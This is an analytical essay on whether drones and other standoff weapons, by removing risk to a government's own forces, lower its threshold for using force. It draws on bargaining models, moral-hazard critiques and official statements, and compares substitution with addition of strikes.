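# Did Removing Risk to One's Own Forces Lower the Threshold for Using Force?

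## What lower risk could change in a decision to use force

Cruise missiles and armed drones let a government attack targets in another country without risking its own soldiers or pilots. The United States fired cruise missiles at targets in Sudan and Afghanistan in 1998, after al-Qaeda attacked two American embassies. On 7 October 2001 it used a Predator drone against the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, who escaped. The crew flew the drone from a mobile station in the car park of the CIA's headquarters in Virginia (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*). Scholars and officials have argued ever since about whether governments that can attack with so little risk to their own forces are more willing to do so.

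The threshold for using force is how large the expected gain must be before a government chooses force over its alternatives. One factor that raises the threshold is own-force risk, the chance that the attacker's own people are killed, wounded or captured. All else equal, lowering that risk should lower the threshold, but it is much less clear by how much, or how many more attacks would follow.

Crews can fire a standoff weapon, such as a cruise missile, from beyond the reach of the target's defences. A drone is an aircraft with no one on board, as opposed to a "crewed" aircraft. The crews of the armed drones in this debate work elsewhere, sometimes thousands of miles away. Both kinds of weapon protect the attacker's personnel, but an armed drone also lets its crew watch a target and choose when to strike. In 2000 an American drone over Afghanistan found a man who matched Osama bin Laden's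 description. The plan was to hit him with a cruise missile, which would have had to fly hundreds of miles while he stayed put, and no order to fire came. The CIA then sought permission to mount missiles on the drone itself. Walsh and Schulzke list two other advantages of drones, less harm to civilians and less need for large bases near the fighting.

A government with drones may strike more often for reasons unrelated to its own casualties, so evidence that drones lead to more force does not by itself show that lower risk is the cause. Di Nucci makes this point in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*. Host governments may tolerate a drone where they would not tolerate troops, journalists find drone operations harder to cover, and different legal procedures apply to them. When Barack Obama defended the American drone programme in 2013, he warned that other kinds of operation would make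 the United States look like an occupying army.

A second difficulty is that nobody observes the strikes a government would have made without the safer weapon. A list of drone strikes doesn't show whether the same government, without drones, would have sent a jet, sent commandos, lodged a protest or done nothing. Lin-Greenberg (2019) faced this problem in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, a study of crises between states, because no one can observe the same incident with both a drone and a crewed aircraft. The study instead used surveys and wargames in which only the type of aircraft varied, which made the comparison clean but the stakes hypothetical.

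### Five meanings of a lower threshold

People who say that drones "lower the threshold" can mean at least five things.

- More first strikes. A government uses force in disputes that it would otherwise have left to diplomats or police, or ignored.
- Weaker reasons for striking. It attacks a courier where it once attacked only commanders, or it acts on thinner intelligence.
- Longer campaigns. Having begun, it carries on, because no series of military funerals presses it to stop.
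- More places struck. It extends a campaign to countries where it would not have risked pilots or troops.
- More wars. Sustained fighting breaks out between parties that would otherwise have settled or left each other alone.

The number of strikes can rise enormously while the number of new conflicts barely changes. A government that hits one militant group every week for ten years carries out more than 500 strikes but starts using force only once. Di Nucci likewise distinguishes a lower threshold from an increase in wars, because the increase is at most a consequence of the lower threshold and other factors can intervene. Di Nucci adds that many people would not call a targeted killing "war", so a count of wars could miss most of the added violence.

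The list also mixes two stages of a conflict: initiation, the first use of force in a dispute, and escalation, a later increase in the intensity or scope of that force. The strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as climbing a ladder of 44 rungs. The same weapon could make initiation more common and escalation less common.

None of the five is bad by definition. Di Nucci discusses an argument by Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu that fear of losing soldiers helped keep the United States out of Rwanda, and that drones might make such humanitarian interventions easier to start.

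### Substitution and addition

A drone strike substitutes if a riskier strike would have happened anyway. It adds if nothing would have happened without the drone.

Suppose a government has decided to destroy a rocket depot just across its border and has four crewed jets ready. The air force receives its first armed drones a week before the raid and sends two of them instead. This is substitution, because the government would have attacked the depot anyway and the drones only removed the risk to pilots from anti-aircraft guns.

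Suppose a militia commander lives in a village deep inside a neighbouring state. Ministers have twice refused a commando raid because the general staff expected to lose two or three soldiers, and the ministers did not think he was worth those losses. When they are offered a drone strike instead, they approve it the same afternoon. This is a case of addition, because the drone leads them to approve an attack they had refused when it put soldiers at risk.

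Suppose ministers value destroying the depot at 30 and killing the commander at 10. On the same scale, they put the expected losses and political trouble at 15 if they send people and 3 if they send a drone. Drones therefore lower the threshold from 15 to 3. The depot is worth attacking either way, but the commander is worth attacking only with a drone. Every added strike is on a target worth between 3 and 15, because the government would have attacked anything worth more anyway and still leaves alone anything worth less. A steep fall in the threshold may thus add very few strikes, if few targets fall in that range. Much of the disagreement about drones is about how many targets do.

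Drone strikes can increase without a government using force more often, since crewed strikes may fall by the same number. A single campaign can include drone strikes that replace other operations and drone strikes that would not otherwise have happened. A government may send a drone in place of a planned raid, find that the drone can stay overhead for hours, and then hit targets it would never have planned to raid.

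### A bargaining model

States in a dispute, unlike the depot and the commander, can make offers and give way, and this changes the effect of a safer weapon. The standard tool for analyzing this is Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from a puzzle. Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, and it usually ends in some settlement, so both would gain by agreeing on that settlement beforehand without fighting. To explain war, we have to identify what stops them.

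In a simple example, two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100 that they can divide. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and A has a 60% chance of winning. Whoever wins, fighting causes losses of 15 for A and 10 for B, in the same units as the prize. War is then worth 60 − 15 = 45 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any share above 45 to war, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves A less than 70. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both prefer to war, here those that give A between 45 and 70.

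If A gets a weapon that spares its soldiers and cuts its losses from fighting from 15 to 2, war becomes worth 58 to A, and the range shrinks to 58–70, less than half its former width. Two states that know all these numbers should still find a deal, but on better terms for A. If they split the range down the middle both before and after the change, A's share rises from 57.5 to 64 without any fighting. Walsh and Schulzke infer from a narrower range that war is more likely. In Fearon's model, a narrower range isn't enough to support that conclusion, because even a narrow range allows peace as long as both sides know where it lies.

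Uncertainty supplies the missing step. Suppose A makes a single demand, which B must accept or fight, and A knows only that B's cost of fighting lies somewhere between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. If A demands 60 + *d*, accepting leaves B with 40 − *d*, while fighting gives it 40 minus its cost. B therefore fights whenever its cost is below *d*, and the chance of that is *d*/20. Writing *c* for A's own cost of war, A can expect

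(*d*/20)(60 − *c*) + (1 − *d*/20)(60 + *d*).

This is largest when *d* = (20 − *c*)/2, so A's best demand is 60 + (20 − *c*)/2 and the chance of war is (1 − *c*/20)/2.

| A's cost of war | Deals both prefer if B's cost is known to be 10 | A's best demand when B's cost is unknown | Chance of war when B's cost is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45–70 | 62.5 | 12.5% |
| 10 | 50–70 | 65 | 25% |
| 5 | 55–70 | 67.5 | 37.5% |
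| 2 | 58–70 | 69 | 45% |

Each extra point A demands gains A a point if B accepts, but makes refusal five percentage points more likely. When refusal means a war that costs A 15, A asks for little more than the 60 that B would always concede. When the war costs A only 2, A demands more. The exact percentages depend on the invented numbers, but under the conditions in Fearon's appendix, which cover a broad range of beliefs about B's cost, a lower cost of war for A leads to a larger demand and a higher risk of fighting.

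The burden of war also shifts from A to B. With losses of only 2 per war, A fights far more often, yet its expected losses from war fall from about 1.9 to 0.9. B's rise from about 0.2 to 2. A government that counted only its own losses would conclude that the new weapon had made the world safer.

Fearon argues that A cannot learn how much B is willing to suffer by asking, because a reputation for toughness brings smaller demands, so B would claim to be willing to suffer a great deal even if it were not. In July 1914, for example, Russian ministers told German diplomats that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect on German beliefs.

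The model produces both substitution and addition. If B's cost is below 2.5, it fights whether or not A has the safer weapon. If its cost is between 2.5 and 9, it fights only when A has the weapon and makes the larger demand. Of the wars A fights with the safer weapon, a little over a quarter would have happened anyway. But an observer who sees one such war and doesn't know B's cost cannot tell which kind it is. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), an article by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, compares explaining a single war in models of this family to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Because a single case fits almost any explanation, researchers would have to look for a safer weapon's effect in the rate of war across many disputes.

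### What the model leaves out

The first omission is retaliation, because the cost of 2 covers only what A loses in the fighting. In 2010 the Pakistani Taliban tried to set off a car bomb in New York in response to American drone strikes, which Lin-Greenberg cites as an example of how a weaker party can hit back. Di Nucci raises the possibility that drones reduce deaths among soldiers but increase them among civilians at home, though without evidence that this has happened. If A's leaders expected retaliation worth 8, their cost would be 10 and the chance of war would be 25% instead of 45%. This applies only if they count retaliation as a cost, and voters may never connect a bomb at home with a strike abroad. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, expects opponents who can no longer reach soldiers to look for other ways to inflict harm, with civilians the most likely target.

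The model also leaves out domestic politics. It treats each state as one person who bears all the costs of war, whereas real leaders order wars that others fight. Fearon sets this problem aside, though he calls it very important in practice. Accounting for it can weaken the case against drones. Suppose a war costs the country 15, but its leader, who is secure in office and has no children in the army, feels only 5. The chance of war is already 37.5% without drones, and a safer weapon that lowers the leader's felt cost to 2 adds only 7.5 percentage points. The effect of safer weapons should be largest where soldiers' deaths do leaders the most political damage, which usually means democracies with a free press and regular elections.

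Governments are not negotiating with many of the people they attack with drones. A state hunting members of a militant group seldom makes them an offer they could accept. The examples of the depot and the commander fit these cases better, and lower risk leads directly to more strikes if there are targets worth attacking only at the lower risk. Walsh and Schulzke note that the reduction in risk is also greatest in such conflicts, because militants can rarely shoot a drone down.

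Two further gaps concern wars between states. First, bargaining can fail for reasons other than uncertainty about costs. Powell (2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even when a bargaining range exists, because the rising side cannot bind itself to honour today's terms once it is stronger. Second, A's resolve may become harder to judge. Gartzke argues that a government that risks only machines reveals little about how much it would be willing to suffer, so its opponent has less reason to give in. Gartzke forecasts that conflicts will become more frequent but less decisive, which would mean both more first strikes and longer campaigns.

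The model allows only two outcomes, a settlement or a war, so it leaves out a single strike that nobody answers. Much of the dispute is about such limited uses of force, and it has produced three views. Critics of drones see moral hazard, in which leaders take more risks because someone else suffers the consequences. Sauer and Schörnig, in *Killer drones*, argue that uncrewed weapons appeal especially to democracies and may leave them more prone to war. Others reply that policy drives the decision whatever the weapon. A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva found no evidence that remote warfare makes war more likely and called the focus on drones a distraction. Evangelista, in *Is War Too Easy?*, offers a comparison that supports this view: American drones have killed several thousand people since 2001, while the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, which put large numbers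 of American troops at risk, and the civil conflicts that followed have killed hundreds of thousands. Lin-Greenberg takes a third position, that drones lead to "more, but milder conflicts". In this view, drones make states quicker to use force, but the resulting clashes are easier to contain because a government that loses a machine has less to avenge than one that loses a pilot.

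## The view that safe strikes make force too easy to choose

Critics of drones hold that leaders think harder before using force when their own soldiers might die, and that weapons which keep soldiers out of danger remove this reason for caution. The political scientist Peter Singer gave the best-known version of this view. In *Wired for War* (Carnegie Council, 2009), a talk on his book, he described an American commander who wrote home about losing a robot that had saved his unit many times. The commander's one consolation was that when a robot dies, "you don't have to write a letter to its mother". Singer returned to the letter in *Do Drones Undermine Democracy?* (2012), where he argued that politicians who can avoid the political consequences of soldiers' deaths stop treating war and peace as weighty matters.

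Singer's evidence is largely about how little attention operations get when they put no Americans at risk. When Obama sent Navy SEALs into Pakistan for 40 minutes for the raid on Osama bin Laden, one of his advisers called it the gutsiest decision of any recent president. Few people discussed the decision to carry out more than 300 drone strikes there. Libyan government forces shot down an uncrewed American helicopter in June 2011, and the next day's newspapers did not report it.

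The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps call the problem a moral hazard. Kaag and Kreps (2012), in *The Moral Hazard of Drones*, begin with Plato's story of Gyges, a shepherd who uses a ring of invisibility to murder a king and take his throne. The ring makes the murder easy but gives Gyges no reason to commit it, and they fear that officials will mistake the ease of a strike for a reason to carry it out. They also suspect that accurate missiles make officials "lax" about whom they target, when terms such as "contingent threat" are so vague. A precise strike can still hit the wrong person, just as a dentist can painlessly remove the wrong tooth. Their book *Drone Warfare* is a little more hopeful, since people far from the passions of combat may have more room to reflect on what they are doing.

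The sociologist Martin Shaw argued that in the wars Western states fought from the 1990s onwards, governments kept their own soldiers safe by passing risk to other people, a practice he called "risk-transfer war". High-altitude bombing passed some of the risk to civilians, and relying on local forces for the ground fighting, as the United States did in Afghanistan in 2001, passed some to allies. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, in *A Theory of the Drone*, attacks the ethics that permits such transfers, which he calls "necro-ethics". *Theory of the drone 11*, a commentary on the book, quotes a doctrine of this kind associated with the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher. It holds that a state needs a compelling reason to endanger any citizen, in or out of uniform, and that it need not risk soldiers in pursuing people involved in terror just because others describe those people as noncombatants.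 Chamayou objects that this reverses the usual order, in which soldiers accept danger so that civilians don't have to.

### The argument in five steps

Together these writers supply an argument with five steps:

1. Fear of losing their own people restrains leaders from using force.
2. Safe weapons remove that fear.
3. No other cost takes its place.
4. So leaders order strikes that they would otherwise not have ordered.
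5. Many of the added strikes are unjustified.

Some critics accept only part of the argument. Singer supports most of the American strikes but objects to how the government decides on them, so he does not accept the fifth step.

Showing that fear of losses restrains leaders would ideally require records of governments that considered an attack and rejected it because their soldiers might die. Evidence about the public is easier to find. Walsh and Schulzke note that support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as American casualties rose. But all three wars continued for years afterwards, so this restraint came late and affected how long to fight more than whether to start. Singer writes that for the first 200 years of American democracy, going to war and bearing risk went together. A piece from the Washington think tank CNAS (2012) calls that account a "civil mythology". Singer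 also points out that by 2012 the United States had no draft, no war bonds and no war taxes, and that Congress had last declared war in 1942. Most of these changes came before armed drones, which somewhat weakens his argument. If the public had already lost so much of its stake in war, drones had less restraint left to remove.

Drones protect their crews. Walsh and Schulzke point out that an enemy could shoot down the entire American drone fleet without killing anyone. But the people who gather intelligence for the strikes can still be at risk. Kreps and Lushenko explain in Good Authority (2021) that the most decisive intelligence comes from the battlefield itself. This may be why the last American operational commander in Afghanistan advised leaving a few thousand soldiers there. A government that withdraws its people from the battlefield can strike without risking their lives, but it knows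 less about whom it is hitting.

Kreps and Lushenko discuss moral hazard in connection with a strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021. The general responsible said that his forces had not had the luxury of studying the suspect's habits. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members, and the troops still there were in great danger. The case fits the argument awkwardly, because fear for their own people seems to have pushed the commanders towards using force.

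Strikes still cost money, kill civilians and cause anger abroad, so the claim that no other harm or expense takes the place of soldiers' deaths is false if taken literally. General Stanley McChrystal, a former commander of American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, said in a Reuters interview carried by Dawn that people hate drones "on a visceral level" and that Americans underestimate the resentment. Henry Crumpton, a former CIA official quoted in *The Moral Case for Drones* (Shane 2012), said the drone war had brought intense scrutiny of civilian deaths, which are harder to hide in the age of YouTube. The Obama administration required "near certainty" that a strike would not hurt civilians, a rule that Dunlap (2016), in *The Moral Hazard of Inaction in War*, considers far stricter than the law demands.

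Such consequences affect the threshold only if leaders take them into account before they decide. A president can relax a self-imposed rule without asking anyone, and Kreps and Lushenko report that Donald Trump appeared to accept "reasonable certainty" where the civilians were adult men. Kaag and Kreps add that civilian deaths from drone strikes accumulate slowly and steadily, so the media can easily overlook the total. Critics can therefore defend a weaker claim, that the remaining consequences are smaller than those of a pilot's death, come later, or are easier to ignore. Even this claim is uncertain for civilian deaths, which in an early survey experiment by Walsh reduced Americans' support for a strike at least as much as American military deaths did.

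In TruePublica's *Drones 'lower threshold of lethal force' academic study finds* (2016), Chris Cole of the campaign group Drone Wars UK identifies the central question as whether drones lead to force "where otherwise no force may have been used" (addition). Providence (2016) asserts that Obama used armed drones in Libya, Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan in ways that he "arguably would not" have used crewed aircraft, but "arguably" is a large qualification. Kreps and Lushenko concede that proving a lower threshold "is not possible" and offer circumstantial evidence. American officials said they preferred to capture terrorists, yet between 2011 and 2013 American forces attempted only three captures of high-profile terrorists, compared with 200 drone strikes. Those figures are consistent with addition, but also with a government that had already decided to act against these men and chose to kill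 them because detaining them had become legally and politically difficult.

Whether the added strikes are unjustified is partly a moral question, but critics can draw some support from how thresholds work. When the threshold falls, the added strikes are the ones the government had not thought worth risking a soldier's life for, like the attack on the militia commander in the earlier example. Walsh suggests that these might include attacks on people who pose little threat, attacks that will probably fail, and attacks that kill civilians along with the target. A campaign could then be justified on average even though most of the strikes that drones added to it were not.

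### Insurance and seat belts

The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. Suppose a driver has a 10% chance each year of a crash that costs 1,000. Taking care would halve that chance, but it is a nuisance the driver would pay 40 a year to avoid. Without insurance, the driver takes care because it saves 50 a year on average. With full insurance, it saves the driver nothing, so the driver stops taking care and the insurer's expected bill rises from 50 to 100. The insurer cannot charge careless drivers more because it cannot see how they drive, but it can make drivers pay the first part of any loss. Here that part must be at least 800, because cutting the chance of losing 800 by five percentage points is worth 40, just enough to offset the nuisance.

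In the insurance analogy, the government is the driver, but it is hard to say who the insurer is. An insurer agrees to carry a risk in return for a premium. With drones, much of the risk to pilots disappears instead of passing to someone else, because no one has to die when a drone crashes. To that extent, drones are more like a price cut than insurance, and governments, like other buyers, tend to buy more when prices fall. The moral complaint concerns the people who live near the added strikes, who never agreed to the risk, receive nothing for it and cannot end the arrangement. Economists would call their losses an externality, like the smoke a factory sends over its neighbours. Allied ground troops are closer to being insurers, since they usually get weapons, money or air support in return for the risk they take on.

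Secrecy plays a part in making force easier to choose, mainly because it keeps voters and legislators from seeing and punishing a government's carelessness. The CIA ran the campaign in Pakistan, and Singer notes that Congress had not held a single vote on it in more than seven years. According to Kreps and Lushenko, drones appeal to policymakers because they "fly under the radar of public opinion". The people living under the strikes see them but cannot vote in the country that carries them out. A government could end much of this secrecy by publishing records of its strikes and the deaths they cause. A compulsory vote on each campaign would return some of the burden of using force to the people who decide on it.

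Kaag and Kreps use "moral hazard" in a loose sense that requires neither an insurer nor secrecy, so their argument does not depend on the insurance analogy. Car safety is a closer comparison. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the safety features American law required in new cars had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously. He estimated that fewer people died inside cars but more died outside them. Later research has mostly found a smaller effect. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that greater use of seat belts saved lives overall, with no significant evidence that belted drivers put others in more danger. People may respond to safety by taking more risks, but the response can be too small to cancel the benefit, so its size has to be measured.

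Drivers who wear seat belts still don't want to crash, which limits how much faster they will drive. The risk to drone crews stays close to zero however many strikes they carry out, so only other concerns can keep the number from rising. Unlike a seat belt, though, a drone can also protect other people, because its crew can wait for bystanders to leave. Suppose crewed aircraft carry out 10 strikes a year and kill two civilians in each, while drones would kill one per strike. Switching to drones would reduce civilian deaths if the government carried out fewer than 20 drone strikes a year, and increase them if it carried out more.

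It isn't safe to assume that each drone strike kills fewer civilians than the strike it replaced. Dorsey and Amaral (2021) cite an analysis of classified data from Afghanistan in 2010–11, in which drone strikes were ten times more likely than conventional air attacks to cause civilian casualties. They also cite a count from Pakistan, where missed strikes on 24 men killed 874 other people. Drones and crewed aircraft may have attacked different kinds of target in Afghanistan, so the comparison there doesn't isolate the effect of the weapon.

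### Officials who accepted the point

Some people who ordered or planned strikes have agreed with the critics about the threshold. McChrystal told a London conference in November 2015 that commanders might accept armed drones more readily as they used and trusted them more, and that this could "lower the threshold" for killing, according to The Guardian's *RAF base may be legitimate target for Isis, says ex-Nato commander* (2015). He feared a persistent state of low-level violence. Truthdig's *Gen. Stanley McChrystal on the Downside of Drones* quotes a BBC interview in which he said that a strike without risk can seem almost antiseptic to the person shooting and saw danger if that "lowers the threshold for taking operations because it feels easy".

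The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future Operating Environment 2035* (2015), a paper on the conditions British forces might face in twenty years' time, makes a more cautious claim. It says that wider use of automated systems will put fewer service members in danger and may therefore alter "the threshold for the use of force". Fewer military deaths would reduce the risk to politicians and might make the public less reluctant to use force. Greater precision could have the same effect by sparing civilians. The passage covers automated systems in general, including those in support roles. The paper treats the change as something to plan for and goes on to make such systems a priority.

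An earlier British paper, the UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK approach to unmanned aircraft systems* (2011), asked more bluntly whether leaders would resort to war far sooner once technology removed the risk of loss. It judged that the force used in Pakistan and Yemen would probably not have reached a similar scale without unmanned aircraft, since only those aircraft flew the missions although capable crewed ones were available. This was a direct claim that unmanned aircraft had increased the use of force, but its factual basis was shaky because the United States had also fired cruise missiles at Yemen in 2009. The paper also described protecting aircrew as morally justified in itself. In *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review of the paper, Shields explains that joint doctrine notes like this one are checked less rigorously than formal doctrine. The ministry took the paper off its website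 after alarming press coverage and restored it six months later, according to Drone Wars UK's *New MoD document on use of drones, same old spin*. The ministry has since replaced the paper.

Greg Bagwell, a former deputy commander of the Royal Air Force, conceded part of the point in Cole's *Interview of Air Marshall Greg Bagwell*, published in 2018. He began to say that a government could target individuals "just as easily" with other weapons, then corrected himself because a drone can watch a compound for 24 hours. He did not mention the safety of the crew. An official can thus agree that drones make strikes easier without agreeing that lower risk to one's own forces is the cause.

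The Air Force historian Daniel Haulman treated the effect as fact, saying, as quoted in Providence, "More willing to lose is more willing to use." Such statements show that people close to the decisions find the mechanism plausible, but not how many strikes it produced.

### When a lower threshold might be welcome

More force means more unjustified force only if few of the added uses are justified. The journalist Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu, whose argument Di Nucci examines, reply that drones could enable just wars as easily as unjust ones. Besides Rwanda, they point to Kosovo, where NATO did intervene in 1999. They argue that fear of casualties made that intervention less effective at preventing atrocities and more harmful to civilians. Dunlap uses the critics' own term to warn of a moral hazard of inaction.

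The threshold example supports this reply by showing that how much a government wants to use force is a poor guide to whether it should. Ministers might value stopping a massacre abroad at only 10, because the victims are not their voters, and refuse to intervene at a cost of 15. The rescue then falls in the same range as the killing of the militia commander, and a safer weapon makes the government willing to do both.

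Di Nucci accepts that some of the added interventions would be just, but leaves open whether they would make up for all the other violence that a lower threshold allows.

Critics reply that drones make force easier to use whether or not the cause is just. David Cortright, a scholar of peace movements, says in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012) that he doesn't object to keeping troops safe, but he fears that drones weaken the moral and political constraints behind just war teaching's presumption against force. Libya in 2011 only partly supports the humanitarian case. NATO set out to prevent massacres, but Singer observes that the operation quickly became an air war in support of regime change, with limited public backing in the United States and no approval from Congress. Rwanda is also a doubtful example, because much of the killing took place at close range, at roadblocks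 and in churches, and stopping it would probably have required people on the ground. Beauchamp and Savulescu refute the idea that a lower threshold is bad in itself, but governments have so far used armed drones far more often to hunt militants and fight wars than to stop massacres.

### Kahn's paradox of riskless warfare

The legal philosopher Paul Kahn raised an objection in 2002 that does not depend on safe weapons leading to more strikes. He argues that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong, such as conscripts, because each side threatens the other, so each soldier acts in something like self-defence. In Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015), he writes that it is "the willingness to die that creates the license to kill".

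If one side faces no danger, its soldiers lose that justification. They need one more like that of the police, who may use lethal force only against particular people who pose a threat. The paradox is that a government ought to protect its soldiers, but if it protects them completely, it loses its justification for killing the soldiers on the other side. When two drones replace four jets in the raid on the depot, a critic worried about moral hazard has no objection, because the raid would have happened anyway. Kahn would still ask what entitles the drones' crews to kill the guards.

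Cole put a version of this view to Bagwell. By the Ministry of Defence's count, British air strikes had killed some 3,000 Islamic State fighters, while enemy action had killed no members of the British forces. Asked whether that was war, Bagwell called it "a way of fighting" and added that an enemy at such a disadvantage will look for other weaknesses. Crewed jets carried out many of those strikes, so the problem, if it is one, did not begin with drones.

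One reply to Kahn is that those fighters threatened many Iraqis and Syrians, and a person may defend others without being in danger. Another is that artillery crews and snipers have long killed from near safety, so Kahn has to say how much risk is enough. An essay published by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, asserts the opposite duty, that a democracy must not send citizens to die in a war it could win without endangering them. The political theorist Michael Walzer repeats his older argument about targeted killing in another essay, and says that it still makes sense when the weapon is a drone but that it leaves him "uneasy".

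## The view that policy, not the weapon, decides when force is used

*Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2016) describes the view that drones do not change how states decide whether to use force. On this view, leaders decide based on a threat, a goal and their beliefs about both, and officials then pick a weapon to suit. The paper illustrates this with a line from the memoirs of Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA and then the Pentagon during some of the heaviest years of American drone strikes. Panetta wrote that calling the campaign against al-Qaeda a "drone program" was a little like calling the First World War a "machine gun program". The political theorist Hans Morgenthau had said much the same of weapons in general, arguing that people do not fight because they have arms, but "have arms because they deem it necessary to fight". Cortright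 quotes Morgenthau's line in Cato Unbound's *License to Kill* (2012) before disagreeing with it.

In its strongest form, the view is that drones lower the value a target must have to justify a strike, but that this does not often change the decision. In the earlier example, drones lowered that threshold from 15 to 3. If leaders value nearly all possible targets at well over 15 or well under 3, they will attack the valuable ones and leave the rest alone, with or without drones. A bombing at home or a new president can change a target's value by far more than the 12 points by which drones lowered the threshold.

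### Drones in place of raids and jets

Cortright argued that commandos in Pakistan would have faced severe risks, so drones gave the United States a military option it would otherwise have lacked. Wittes (2012), in *The Droneless Counterfactual*, calls this naive. He argues that politicians may find a large troop commitment unthinkable while they have a smaller option, but reconsider once that option is gone. He expects that without drones, American involvement in Pakistan would have been "messier, greater, and bloodier on both sides".

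This claim is about the whole campaign and would be hard to believe of each strike. Kreps (2018), in *The Perils and Prospects of Drone Proliferation*, questions whether the alternative to 500 drone strikes was 500 special forces strikes. Wittes can reply that the alternative was one much larger operation, in which case drones would have reduced the violence even while adding hundreds of strikes. Daniel Byman, in Brookings' *Why Drones Work*, also compares drones with ground troops and a large air campaign, and notes that both alternatives would violate the host country's sovereignty more. Drones look humane next to such intrusive alternatives, but a president was also less likely to choose those alternatives, so drones are less likely to have replaced them.

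It is easier to believe that drones substituted for crewed jets where a government flew both in the same campaign. Reaper drones carried out 205 of the British strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2015, or about 39%, according to Kreps's figures, and crewed jets carried out the rest. In the American-led campaign in the same countries, drones carried out 875 of 3,800 air strikes between August 2014 and May 2015, according to R&D World's *Researchers Separate Drone Fact from Fiction* (2016). Both governments had already accepted the risk to pilots, and jets could probably have flown many of the drones' missions, though not those that required watching a building all day.

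The militants whom the United States attacked in Pakistan and Yemen had no sophisticated air defences, so the skies were safe for drones and fairly safe for pilots. Using a drone there instead of a jet therefore removed much less risk than using one instead of a commando team. If drones led to more strikes than jets would have, their endurance or the host governments' tolerance of them may explain more of the increase than the safety of the crew.

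### Costs that remain

Critics argue that nothing else replaces soldiers' deaths as a restraint on using force, but in a long war the cost of the machines comes close. A Reaper costs $30 million to $50 million, and Pandey, in *US Lost 45 MQ-9 Reaper Drones In War*, puts American losses in the war with Iran that began in February 2026 at about $1.3 billion. A long war also uses up weapons that would otherwise be available for wars elsewhere. Pentagon officials worried that the war with Iran was using up drones, cruise missiles and air-defence interceptors faster than industry could replace them, according to Ynet's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026).

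Large drones also need runways within range, communications links and people to interpret what the cameras see. *Military Drones* (Anderson, 2016) cites research by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli suggesting that these requirements will hold many states back. The United States has bases across the world, but many of them depend on the consent of other governments, whose citizens may object. Jordan and Egypt are American partners, but 90% of Jordanians and 87% of Egyptians opposed American drone strikes in a 2014 Pew survey that Kreps cites. Drones also don't remove the risk of retaliation or the need for informants on the ground, both discussed above.

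These consequences restrain governments, but most of them follow crewed attacks as well. Suppose that angry allies and the risk of retaliation raise the threshold for any attack by 20, whatever the weapon. Drones then lower the threshold from 35 to 23 instead of from 15 to 3, which is still a drop of 12. The government uses force less often overall, but it attacks targets worth between 23 and 35 only because it has drones. These consequences reduce the number of strikes that drones add if few targets are worth that much, or if the consequences fall mainly on drone attacks.

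### Slow drones and air defences

*Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), the academic article that sceptics of a drone revolution can most readily cite, only partly supports the policy view. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined what the drones of the time could do in six settings and rejected both the prediction that drones would transform world politics and the claim that they changed nothing.

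The first setting the article examined was counterterrorism, where it found a large effect, partly because the targets can rarely shoot back. In *Researcher illustrates impact of drone usage in areas of conflict* (Disanto, 2016), Horowitz explained that removing the risk to pilots makes some states, "especially democracies", more likely to attack suspected militants. The article therefore agrees with critics about the kind of force that worries them most.

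They expected drones to have little effect in wars between states. The drones of 2016 were slow and could not defend themselves. The original Predator flew at 84 miles per hour. Mike Hostage, an American general, called such aircraft "useless in a contested environment". Like other aircraft, drones also cannot hold territory.

The authors thought that drones might even help to keep the peace by making crises less likely to break out. Rivals can use drones to watch a disputed border for less money than crewed reconnaissance, and without risking a crew. If a state knows its neighbour will see its tanks gathering, it has less to gain from a surprise attack, and the neighbour has less reason to panic when it sees no tanks. But this benefit comes from the drones' cameras rather than their missiles, and cameras show only part of what rivals need to know. In the bargaining model above, A asks for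 too much because it doesn't know how much loss B would accept, and cameras can't show that.

The authors also doubted that drones would help one state coerce another, because a threat works only if the state can carry it out. They expected larger effects inside countries. An autocrat with armed drones needs to persuade fewer soldiers to fire on their fellow citizens, and militant groups could use small drones as guided bombs.

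The technical part of this assessment is now out of date. It had noted that swarms, stealth or speed could change its conclusions. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) ranked drone warfare among the century's most important security developments and cited Azerbaijan's use of armed drones that autumn. In Ukraine, the change came largely from cheap drones in great numbers. At a Hoover Institution event in March 2025, Horowitz described Iran's Shahed-136, a drone that destroys itself on its target. It costs less than $100,000, flies about 1,000 kilometres and carries 50 to 100 kilograms of explosive. A government could buy 300 for the price of one Reaper. Russia has fired huge numbers of them at Ukraine, whose defenders can shoot down most of a wave and still suffer damage from the rest.

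The Reaper has proved as vulnerable as claimed. *US Lost 25% of Its Reaper Drones During Iran War* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the United States lost at least 45 in that war, about a quarter of the fleet, after losing more than 20 over Yemen in 2024 and 2025. But commanders kept sending them. Air defences make a drone less useful without endangering its crew, so a government that can afford the machines may go on flying them where it would hesitate to send a pilot. Air defences therefore limit what slow drones can achieve against a state more than they limit how readily a government will use them.

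### Wars that put many soldiers at risk

Governments also start wars that put large numbers of their own people at risk. Russia sent well over 100,000 soldiers into Ukraine in February 2022 and began firing Shahed drones only that autumn, so those drones did not start the war.

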